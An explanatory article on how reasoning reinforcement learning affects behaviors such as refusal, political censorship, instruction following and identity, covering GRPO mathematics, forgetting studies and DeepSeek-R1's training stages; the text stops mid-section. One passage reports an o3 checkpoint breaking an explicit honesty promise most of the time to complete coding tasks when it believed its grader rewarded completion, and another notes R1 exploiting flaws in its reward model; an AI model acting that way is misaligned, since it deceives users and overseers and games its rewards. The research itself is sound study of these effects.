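# Which trained-in behaviors survive reasoning reinforcement learning and which erode

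## How a reasoning model is trained, and what it means for a behavior to survive

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, because its developers rewarded it for reaching correct results. When that training begins, the model usually has habits from earlier stages. It declines to help with weapons, keeps to a requested format, gives its own name and its maker's, and in some cases avoids subjects that a government considers sensitive. Rewarding correct mathematics or working code does not directly target most of these habits. Some change anyway, some stay the same, and some fade and then return because the developer trained them in again.

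DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the usual example. It heavily censors Chinese political topics, but its own developers rate its built-in safety as only moderate in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Whether reasoning training explains this contrast depends on what happened at each stage of training.

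### The order of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than following instructions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that the pretraining objective does not distinguish answers people would want from answers they would not.

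Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce example answers to a set of prompts. Preference training usually follows. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

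Reasoning reinforcement learning (reasoning RL) replaces human judgment with an automatic check of whether the final answer matches the known one or the program passes its tests. Its technical name is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The amount of data differs enormously between stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version on about 2.25 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 RL prompts. About 86,000 of the SFT examples concerned safety, and only 290 concerned the model's identity.

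Few developers now run through the training stages only once. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical training guide, describes the frontier recipe as a loop in which each stage supplies material for the next. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went through SFT, RL, SFT and RL again. *Rufus-Air* (2026) sets out eight stages: SFT, then RL for reasoning, for coding and for following instructions, then three rounds of training on agent tasks, and finally RLHF. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) also covers methods that run imitation and RL at the same time, so there is no point between the two at which to save a copy of the model. A released reasoning model has therefore often had a lot of other training after its reasoning RL.

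### One step of reasoning RL

Much of this work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. Take a competition problem with a numerical answer. The current model writes 16 separate attempts, each with a thinking section (the reasoning before the answer) and a final result. Sampling involves chance, so the attempts differ. A program extracts each result, compares it with the known one, and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO then turns the rewards into "advantages", which measure how each attempt did against the rest of its group:

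$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. The update raises the probability of the four correct attempts and lowers that of the other twelve, in proportion to their advantages. If only one attempt were correct, its advantage would be about 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

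Wang and colleagues emphasize that GRPO computes one advantage for the whole attempt and applies it to every token. A decisive line of algebra and a passing remark in the same correct attempt therefore receive the same advantage.

In each training step, Guo and colleagues used 32 problems, with a group of 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts in total. They trained R1-Zero, an experimental model, by RL straight from a base model for 10,400 such steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also earned a reward for enclosing its reasoning in the required tags, weighted equally with the reward for accuracy. Once every attempt in a group uses the tags, that part of the reward cancels out of the formula.

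The full GRPO objective also includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, weighted by a coefficient, β. This penalty may do little to preserve earlier behaviors, because in practice it can be weak or absent. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the reference moved along with the training. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty, which they describe as common practice. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

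### The behaviors at issue

The habits that earlier stages put into a model, here called trained-in behaviors, fall into five groups.

- Harm refusal is declining a request because the answer could help someone do damage.
- Political censorship is refusing, or giving an official line on, topics that a government finds sensitive and that other developers' models discuss. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, give an example in which R1, asked for the history of Taiwan's independence movement, skips its reasoning and produces a paragraph declaring Taiwan an inalienable part of China.
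- Formatting, choice of language and obedience to explicit instructions form a third group, with requests such as a word limit or a fixed number of bullet points.
- Identity and persona cover the name a model gives itself, the developer it credits, and the character it keeps up in conversation.
- Abstention is saying that a question has no answer or that the model does not know it. Statements of confidence belong with it.

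SFT datasets routinely mix this kind of material with reasoning data. The one for Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combines mathematics and software engineering with dialogue, role-playing, safety and instruction following.

An answer check doesn't measure most trained-in behaviors. A geometry problem gives the model no reason to refuse or to mention Taiwan, and the check only compares the model's final answer with the correct one, whatever name the model gave itself or tone it used. Developers sometimes add rewards for format or language, though, as DeepSeek did. The answer check can also affect abstention. If it gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong guess. When some attempts at a problem succeed, the abstaining ones score below the group average, so training makes them less likely.

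### Survives, erodes, reinstalled

A behavior survives if it is as frequent after reasoning RL as it was before, and erodes if it is less frequent. It is reinstalled if the developer trained it in again, during the RL or in a later stage. A behavior can both erode and be reinstalled. In the finished model, a refusal habit that never weakened looks the same as one that collapsed and came back through more safety training. Telling them apart requires a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through the process.

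These definitions concern what a model does, which can differ from what it represents internally. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. A behavior can therefore become rare in the output while the information behind it stays in the network, so erosion as defined here does not imply that the model has permanently lost anything.

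Laubrock also shows why checkpoints are useful. He had copies of two of the models from successive training stages, and in both the change occurred during SFT. Comparing only the base and finished models could not have shown at which stage it occurred.

### The before-and-after test

A sound test therefore runs the same prompts on the checkpoints from just before and just after the RL stage and compares their answers prompt by prompt. Both runs must use the same prompt template, the same sampling settings, and the same rule on whether the thinking section is scored. Ettinger and colleagues' evaluation suite strips the thinking section before scoring, so it measures only the text that reaches the user.

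Outsiders can run such a test only where developers publish the intermediate copies. Olmo 3 is one such release. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces another, with checkpoints from pretraining through SFT, DPO and RL. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues report the same tests after each stage and at two points in the RL run:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
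|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat answers, compared by a judge model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The AlpacaEval score is 69.1 at both the SFT checkpoint and the last one, so comparing only those two would miss that preference training added 9.5 points and RL removed them. That swing is far larger than the variation of about 1.2 points that the team measured between repeated runs. RL removed the gain even though about a fifth of its prompts were general chat, which a judge model scored. The recipe does not always have this effect. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the score rose slightly during RL, from 50.6 to 52.1.

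The instruction-following score dipped during preference training, then rose well above its earlier level during RL. But more than a quarter of the RL prompts specifically rewarded instruction following, and only a second run without those prompts could establish whether the behavior would have survived on its own. The safety score also rose, steeply in the later steps, even though the RL data contained no dedicated safety set. The judged chat prompts may have contributed to that rise.

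A test can also compare checkpoints from a single RL run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late checkpoint from the capabilities-focused run behind OpenAI's o3 model, which included no safety training. The experimenters trained each checkpoint further on invented documents about what its grader rewards, then counted how often it broke an explicit promise of honesty to complete a coding task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting level. Only RL separates the two checkpoints, so RL accounts for this difference, though the paper qualifies the conclusion with "may".

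### Comparisons that mislead

Most published comparisons fall short of this standard, usually because the right checkpoints are not public.

The most common substitute is to compare a company's released chat model with its released reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. But Guo and colleagues trained R1 from V3's base model, not its chat model, and R1's last stage included a reward for safe answers. Any difference between the two released models could come from any stage they do not share. The problem is worse with newer models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists by SFT and GRPO, then merging more than ten of them into one model, which learns to match their token probabilities on text it generates. The released model never went through a mixed RL stage of its own, so there is no checkpoint from just before such a stage to test.

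Distilled models are smaller models that learn by imitating the written reasoning of a larger one. Tables often list them as reasoning models, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) classes the method as a form of SFT, with anywhere from about 10,000 to more than a million examples. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared several models trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection. The starting model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the prompts, and after RL on mathematics the figure was 15.7%. Two models that other groups had trained from the same starting model by imitating reasoning traces reached 27.5% and 50.3%. Classing those two as reasoning RL models would wrongly attribute the damage from imitation to RL.

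The starting point matters too, because a model cannot lose a habit it never had, and many RL experiments begin from a base model or something close to one. Cho and colleagues tested several starting points, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that answered 62.6% of the BeaverTails prompts harmfully before any RL. Afterwards the rate was 52.6% in one version and 38.0% in another. Pooled over all their models and five sets of prompts, harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points, and they conclude that RLVR maintains safety. On BeaverTails, however, the rate rose in the models that began with real refusal training. It rose in the 32-billion-parameter model, as described above, and in its 7-billion-parameter relative it went from 14.3% to 17.1% after training on mathematics and to 14.9% after training on code. These rises are modest, and the larger model's rate barely moved on the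 four smaller prompt sets. Still, the pooled average is weak evidence about whether refusal survives, because it includes models that had little refusal to lose.

Finally, the choice of prompts can make two models that behave identically look different. Naseh and colleagues wanted to describe R1's censorship, so they gathered questions on sensitive Chinese topics, removed those that other companies' models flagged as unsafe, and kept only the ones that R1 censored, about 10,030 in all. This selection suits their purpose, but it biases comparisons of R1 with DeepSeek-V3 or with distilled models, because R1 scores close to 100% by construction and every other model can only match it or score lower. Suppose two checkpoints each censor any given question half the time, at random. If we keep only the questions that the later checkpoint censored on one try, it appears to censor everything while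 the earlier one censors half. If we instead keep only the questions that the earlier checkpoint refused, censorship appears to erode when it hasn't. An easy remedy is to fix the list of prompts by topic before either checkpoint answers them.

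## How rewarding correct answers changes behavior that is not rewarded

Rewarding correct answers can change a habit that the reward doesn't measure, if the habit is correlated with correctness. For example, if a model starts some solutions with a polite preamble and others with an equation, and the second kind is right more often, rewarding right answers makes preambles rarer. A short calculation gives the size of this effect for problems in the training mix, but not for prompts that never appear in it, such as a request for help with a weapon. Behavior on those prompts can change only because all prompts share the same weights, and the size of that change has to be measured by experiment.

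### The ideal result of training

For a single problem, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model writes the attempt $y$, counting the reasoning and the final answer together. Let $r(y)$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference copy of the model. The training objective with a KL penalty is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

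The first sum is the model's accuracy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference copy, measured in nats, which is zero when the two models agree on every probability and grows as their probabilities differ more.

To find the best possible $\pi$, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substituting it into the objective gives

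$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The ideal trained model is therefore a reweighted copy of the reference model. The reference probability of each correct attempt is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, and then the probabilities of all attempts, correct or wrong, are divided by $Z$ so that they sum to 1. The ratio between the probabilities of any two correct attempts stays the same as in the reference model.

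Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, a study of how RLVR affects role-play, group the attempts by style. A style $s$ can be any recognizable feature, such as a preamble, a language or a character's voice. Let $\mu(s)$ be the fraction of the reference model's attempts in that style that reach the right answer. That fraction gains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ and the rest keeps the factor 1, so the style as a whole ends up with

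$$\pi^*(s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\left[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu(s)\right]$$

A style's multiplier depends on the style only through $\mu(s)$. A style that never reaches the right answer, such as declining to attempt a solvable problem, keeps a multiplier of 1. As β falls, the other styles' multipliers grow and this style's share shrinks toward zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a model writes 60% of its attempts at a problem in style A, with an accuracy of 0.4, and 40% in style B, with an accuracy of 0.6. At β = 0.5, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 7.39, so the multiplier is 1 + 6.39 × 0.4 ≈ 3.56 for A and 1 + 6.39 × 0.6 ≈ 4.83 for B. Multiplying by the starting shares gives 2.133 for A and 1.933 for B. A's share therefore falls by 7.5 percentage points, to 2.133 / 4.066 ≈ 52.5%, even though the reward does not depend on style.

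Replacing the reference copy during training has the same effect as a smaller β. After one full round, the new reference contains the factor $e^{r/\beta}$. A second round multiplies by that factor again, which gives $e^{2r/\beta}$. Two rounds at β = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to one round at β = 0.25, and $k$ rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/$k$.

| β | Share of A | Overall accuracy | Share of A if each style's accuracy is fixed |
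|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.48 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.87 | 0.501 |
| 0.25 | 0.504 | 0.98 | 0.403 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the second column, A's share falls no lower than 0.50, because only correct attempts remain as β approaches zero, and the reference model wrote equally many of them in each style (0.60 × 0.4 = 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24). If A and B had been equally accurate, their multipliers would have been identical and A's share would have stayed at 0.60 for every β.

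In the style formula, training can raise accuracy within each style by removing its wrong attempts. The last column instead assumes that each style's success rate stays constant. This assumption comes from *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a theoretical paper on how RL selects among reasoning patterns, and is based on experiments in which these rates often stayed stable during training. The model can then become more accurate only by changing styles. The multiplier becomes $e^{\mu(s)/\beta}$, and the less accurate style disappears completely. So whether a slightly less accurate habit survives depends heavily on whether the model can learn to be right while keeping it.

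In practice, RL narrows the range of approaches a model takes to a question, but on average more than two remain. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model before and after RL on mathematics, using 240 questions and 16 attempts at each. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, but after RL all 16 attempts used the same one.

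Another 12.7% of the trained model's attempts followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. RL may not have invented these strategies, because 16 attempts would miss a strategy with a 2% probability about 72% of the time. Reweighting can make a rare strategy common, and could do the same to a rare habit.

### Drift as a covariance

Cho and colleagues turn the same reweighting into a bound on how far a behavior can drift. Let $b$ be 1 if an attempt shows the behavior and 0 if it does not, and let $w = e^{r/\beta}$ be the attempt's weight. Then

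$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[b] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[b]\right| \le \frac{\left|\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(b, w)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

The covariance between a behavior and the weight is positive if the behavior occurs more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, and negative if it occurs less often. For the ideal model, the change in the behavior's frequency equals this covariance divided by the average weight, so the sign of the covariance gives the direction of the drift. In the worked example, the covariance between style A and the weight is −0.307 and the average weight is 4.07. Their ratio is −0.075, which matches A's fall from 0.60 to 0.525.

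If a behavior and success are statistically independent, their covariance is zero and the behavior does not change. Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed answer check brings safety close to independence because it gives no reward outside its target tasks, and they use this result to explain the small safety changes in most of their measurements. But their proof assumes independence. That assumption is plausible for the name a model gives itself while solving an equation, but much less plausible for the language it reasons in, the length of its answers or its willingness to guess, all of which can affect whether it gets the answer right.

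They also prove that, even when independence fails, the drift cannot exceed the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between the trained model and its reference. This bound is loose. In the worked example at β = 0.5, it allows a shift of 78 percentage points, while the actual shift is 7.5. As β approaches zero, the bound rises above 100 points for any problem the model initially solved less than half the time, so it no longer limits the drift.

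### Prompts outside the training mix

All these formulas describe one prompt at a time, and only prompts in the training mix. Harmful requests are not in the mix, so they earn no reward, and the KL penalty doesn't apply to them because it is computed on the same problems as the reward. Training can still change how the model responds to them, because a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that improves its algebra can also change how it answers a question about explosives. If the model instead stored its behavior in a table with a separate row for each prompt, the rows for harmful requests would never change.

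Cheng and colleagues derive how this would work in a simplified model. They describe each prompt by a fixed list of numbers, its features, and let training adjust only how the features translate into a choice of strategy. For a prompt $x'$ outside the training set $x_1, \dots, x_n$, they prove that

$$\pi(s|x') \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(s|x') \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\pi(s|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s|x_i)}\right]^{c(x',\,x_i)}$$

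The fraction is the change in the strategy's probability on a training prompt. The exponent $c(x', x_i)$ is the overlap between the features of the two prompts. The change does not carry over to the other prompt when the overlap is 0, carries over in full when it is 1, and reverses when it is negative.

This formula also applies to the worked example, with styles in place of strategies. Suppose style A also starts at 0.60 on an untrained prompt. If that prompt has an overlap of 0.5 with a single training prompt, A falls to about 0.563. If it has an overlap of only 0.05 with each of 100 training prompts, the exponents add up to 5 and A falls to about 0.24, much further than on the training prompts themselves. Many small overlaps can therefore change behavior more than one large overlap. The theorem assumes that the features stay frozen and that the training prompts do not overlap with one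 another. Neither assumption is true of a real network, so the theorem does not predict how large the effect will be in practice.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a related "winner-take-all" effect among the training problems. Models tend to apply strategies from problems they solve easily to other problems, which displaces previously learned behaviors.

Cheng and colleagues also found that training on mathematics affected other behavior, and that the effect depended on the model and the mix of problems. They trained the Qwen3 model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. Qwen's score for following checkable instructions fell from 66.2 to 59.6, and its accuracy on a test of refusals fell from 74.0 to 66.3. Gemma's scores fell only slightly, from 69.3 to 68.1 on instructions and from 77.1 to 75.9 on refusals. When they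 added 5,000 coding problems in a second Qwen run, the refusal score fell less, to 70.6, but the instruction score fell further, to 56.7.

### How much reasoning RL forgets

Researchers usually study spillover as forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new task. RL generally causes less of it than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with a correct-or-not reward and no KL penalty. They did dozens of runs with different settings and tested the models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those trained with RL lost much less performance on these benchmarks.

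Of the quantities Shenfeld and colleagues tested, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task's prompts. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58% in the image experiment.

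Two further comparisons tested why RL moves the model less than SFT does. In RL, unlike SFT, the model learns from its own attempts (on-policy training), and it learns to avoid wrong attempts as well as repeat right ones. A version of RL that ignored the wrong attempts forgot about as little as GRPO, while a method that used right and wrong answers from outside sources forgot about as much as SFT. The protection against forgetting therefore comes from on-policy data. Reinforcing an attempt that the model was already fairly likely to produce takes only a small adjustment, whereas a human-written or borrowed solution may be one that the model would almost never produce.

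Two further experiments support this explanation. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model caused no more forgetting than RL. In the image experiment, the team could work out which correct labels were closest to the model's existing behavior, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) independently found that fine-tuning on text generated during RL reduces forgetting.

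How well KL divergence predicts forgetting is less settled. In *Retaining by Doing*, the two have a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets, so KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset, but on another the correlation with lost instruction following was often negative. Each comparison used only six models. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), which uses a different measure of drift, two models had moved almost exactly the same distance, but one retained 95% of its earlier performance and the other 83%.

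A simple bound helps explain these mixed results. *TMS* (2026) proves that a model's average score on a set of prompts can change by at most the average of $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, with the KL divergence measured on those same prompts. For instance, a divergence of 0.02 nats on requests for dangerous help would limit the change in the refusal rate to 20 percentage points. A divergence measured on mathematics problems does not guarantee a limit for other prompts. It is a useful proxy only to the extent that changes in the model's behavior on mathematics go along with changes elsewhere.

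Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on four tasks in turn: number puzzles, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no reading questions. After each task, they compared the KL divergence on that task with the average on the other three. Over three runs, the divergence on the other tasks was about 23% as large. The instruction-following score rose from 79.7 to 81.7 over the first three tasks, then dropped to 78.4 after the fourth. The spillover was modest, but all four tasks are questions with definite answers, so the ratio may be quite different for a harmful request.

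Most of these benchmarks also measure abilities such as coding or general knowledge, rather than the habits at issue here. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) is more relevant. It first trained models to be safe, using GRPO, and then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics with settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive. Scores for both safety and helpfulness fell as the models moved further from their starting point. *RL's Razor* would predict this pattern, which here affected a behavior that an earlier training stage had deliberately instilled.

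### Few weights change, but that is weak protection

RL also seems to leave most of a network's parameters unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined ten models and seven training algorithms and found that RL changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters. An optimistic reading is that older behaviors survive because they are stored in the parameters that RL doesn't change.

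Much of this sparsity came from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that loses any change smaller than a few tenths of a percent of the weight's size. RL makes many such small changes. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the model performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accounted for the rounding and still found that RL left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, while SFT typically left 0.6% to 18.8%. They also found that RL's visible changes tend to avoid a network's "principal" weights, the ones that contribute most to the dominant patterns in each weight matrix, while SFT tends to alter them.

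Which weights change depends more on the network than on what it is trained on. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one typical weight matrix, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for sets chosen at random. When they rearranged the weights of individual layers without changing the network's behavior, the overlap in those layers fell to chance level.

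Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern of changes in models that had learned to follow instructions through preference training. Reasoning RL on mathematics may therefore alter the same kinds of weights that earlier training changed to instill habits, rather than a separate set. But overlap between weights alone does not show that learning one behavior will disrupt another.

A small update can also have a large effect. Hoy and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves toward those that score well. GRPO's total change to the weights was about 94 times smaller. But when they moved the weights further in each method's direction after training had stopped, general knowledge and instruction following deteriorated faster per unit of distance in GRPO's direction than in the evolution strategies direction or a random direction.

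### When the KL penalty is weak or absent

Cho and colleagues' guarantee assumes training with a KL penalty, so its practical value depends on the penalty coefficient β. In the worked example, going from 48% accuracy to 100% while staying as close as possible to the reference model requires a KL divergence of log(1/0.48), or about 0.73 nats. At β = 0.5, this reduces the reward by 0.37, while the higher accuracy adds 0.52. At β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1, the penalty is 0.0007. Even for a problem that the model initially solves once in a thousand attempts, the penalty for reaching 100% is only 0.007. A penalty this small will not prevent any change that makes answers noticeably more accurate.

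DeepSeek weakened the penalty further by regularly replacing the reference copy. If R1-Zero had reached the ideal solution in each of the 26 periods between replacements, the effective β would have been about 0.00004. Cho and colleagues trained their smaller model with a β of 0.0001 and their larger one with 0.001, so a strong penalty cannot explain why their models' safety stayed roughly stable.

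In theory, even a tiny penalty favors the solution closest to the reference among all those that answer every problem correctly, so a habit that has no effect on accuracy stays where it was. Theorists disagree about what happens when β is exactly zero, as it was for Olmo 3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL still ends at the closest solution, while Cheng and colleagues find that the model collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

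The proofs reach different conclusions because they model training differently. Shenfeld and colleagues treat each update as an exact projection onto a better distribution, while Cheng and colleagues follow the gradient of a simple network, in which common strategies get larger updates than rare ones. Actual GRPO runs are closer to the gradient version, with sampling noise added. Even if two styles are equally accurate, one will do better by luck in some groups of 16 attempts, and without a penalty nothing restores the original balance between them.

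Most recipes keep one other safeguard, clipping. Within a single update, clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%. Zhu and colleagues show that this limits the KL divergence of each step even when β is zero. But it limits the distance from the previous step's model, not from the original one, so small steps in a consistent direction can add up over thousands of updates.

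A stronger penalty would not fully solve the problem either, because it applies to the wrong prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, a direct reply to *RL's Razor*. They trained image-and-text models on five tasks in succession, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged 59.3% immediately after GRPO training on each task, but only 48.5% across all five tasks at the end. With a KL penalty, the figures were 58.7% and 52.2%. SFT had the largest drop, from 62.8% to 40.3%. The penalty reduced forgetting somewhat for this model, but it did not do so consistently across three model sizes, and it always made new tasks harder to learn.

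*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) identifies conditions under which a penalty protects old behavior. In its mathematical model, RL disturbs an old behavior by only an exponentially small amount if the old and new behaviors are well separated and the training target explicitly includes the old one. A reward for correct mathematics does not include refusals in that target.

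Luo and colleagues tried to preserve performance on earlier tasks without keeping the data from those tasks. Their method finds the weights that changed most during previous tasks and penalizes further changes to them. Final accuracy rose to 67.3%, versus 55.9% for the best competing RL method. Protecting a random set of weights of the same size gave 56.2%, so the gain came from choosing the right weights and not simply from restricting the update.

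## DeepSeek-R1's political censorship and the stage that put it there

DeepSeek-R1 censors most direct questions about sensitive Chinese politics, and DeepSeek trained it with a large amount of reasoning RL. The censorship most likely entered R1 after the first round of that RL, through fine-tuning data, a safety reward or both. According to DeepSeek, the company ran that first round on weights that it later set aside. This account does not fit the usual reading that the censorship came first and survived the RL.

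### The four stages of R1's training

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages, and Guo and colleagues label the checkpoints at the end of them Dev1, Dev2, Dev3 and R1.

Dev1 came from a small round of SFT, the "cold start". The team collected thousands of reasoning prompts, sampled several solutions to each from R1-Zero, and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, helped rewrite the solutions in a more conversational style. The team then fine-tuned V3's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on the rewritten examples.

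Dev2 came from running reasoning RL on Dev1, using prompts in mathematics, code, science and logic. Training rewarded correct answers and keeping the thinking section in one language.

Dev3 came from a far larger round of SFT, with 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were correct solutions that Dev2 had generated for reasoning problems. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, and Guo and colleagues drew some of these from V3's own SFT data.

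R1 came from a final 1,700 steps of RL on Dev3. The preprint of the same paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), specifies that the first 1,300 steps used only reasoning problems, and the last 400 added general prompts and preference-based rewards. In those 400 steps, one reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. DeepSeek had trained the safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe under the company's guidelines. The team kept this phase short because longer training on preference rewards led the language model to exploit flaws in the reward model.

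Guo and colleagues publish test results for every checkpoint, including these:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (checkable instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult chat prompts, compared by a judge model) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
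| SimpleQA (factual questions in English) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-SimpleQA (factual questions in Chinese) | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |

Reasoning RL is the only training step between Dev1 and Dev2. Across that step, math scores rose by 15 points and instruction-following scores stayed level, while AlpacaEval scores rose by 5.7 points and Arena-Hard scores fell by 3.8. Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning-focused RL has limited influence on user-preference benchmarks. None of the 21 rows in the full table measures refusal or censorship, so the table cannot show whether reasoning RL changed either.

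Chat behavior changed most between Dev3 and R1, when the AlpacaEval score rose by 25.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 16.7. Most of this change probably came from the preference rewards, which were used only in the last 400 steps. A short phase at the end of training was therefore enough to substantially change R1's answers to ordinary requests, and it could have changed its answers about politics too.

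### Dev3 started from the base model

Whether anything from the first RL stage could survive in R1 depends on which model the large SFT round started from. If DeepSeek fine-tuned Dev2, R1 inherited weights that had been through reasoning RL twice. If DeepSeek started again from the base model, R1 inherited only the text that Dev2 wrote.

Published accounts are consistent with both versions. In their main text, Guo and colleagues describe the cold start and the first RL stage, then write that they applied SFT "once more", which sounds like further training of the same model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), an audit of what models refuse to discuss, also presents the pipeline as an unbroken sequence.

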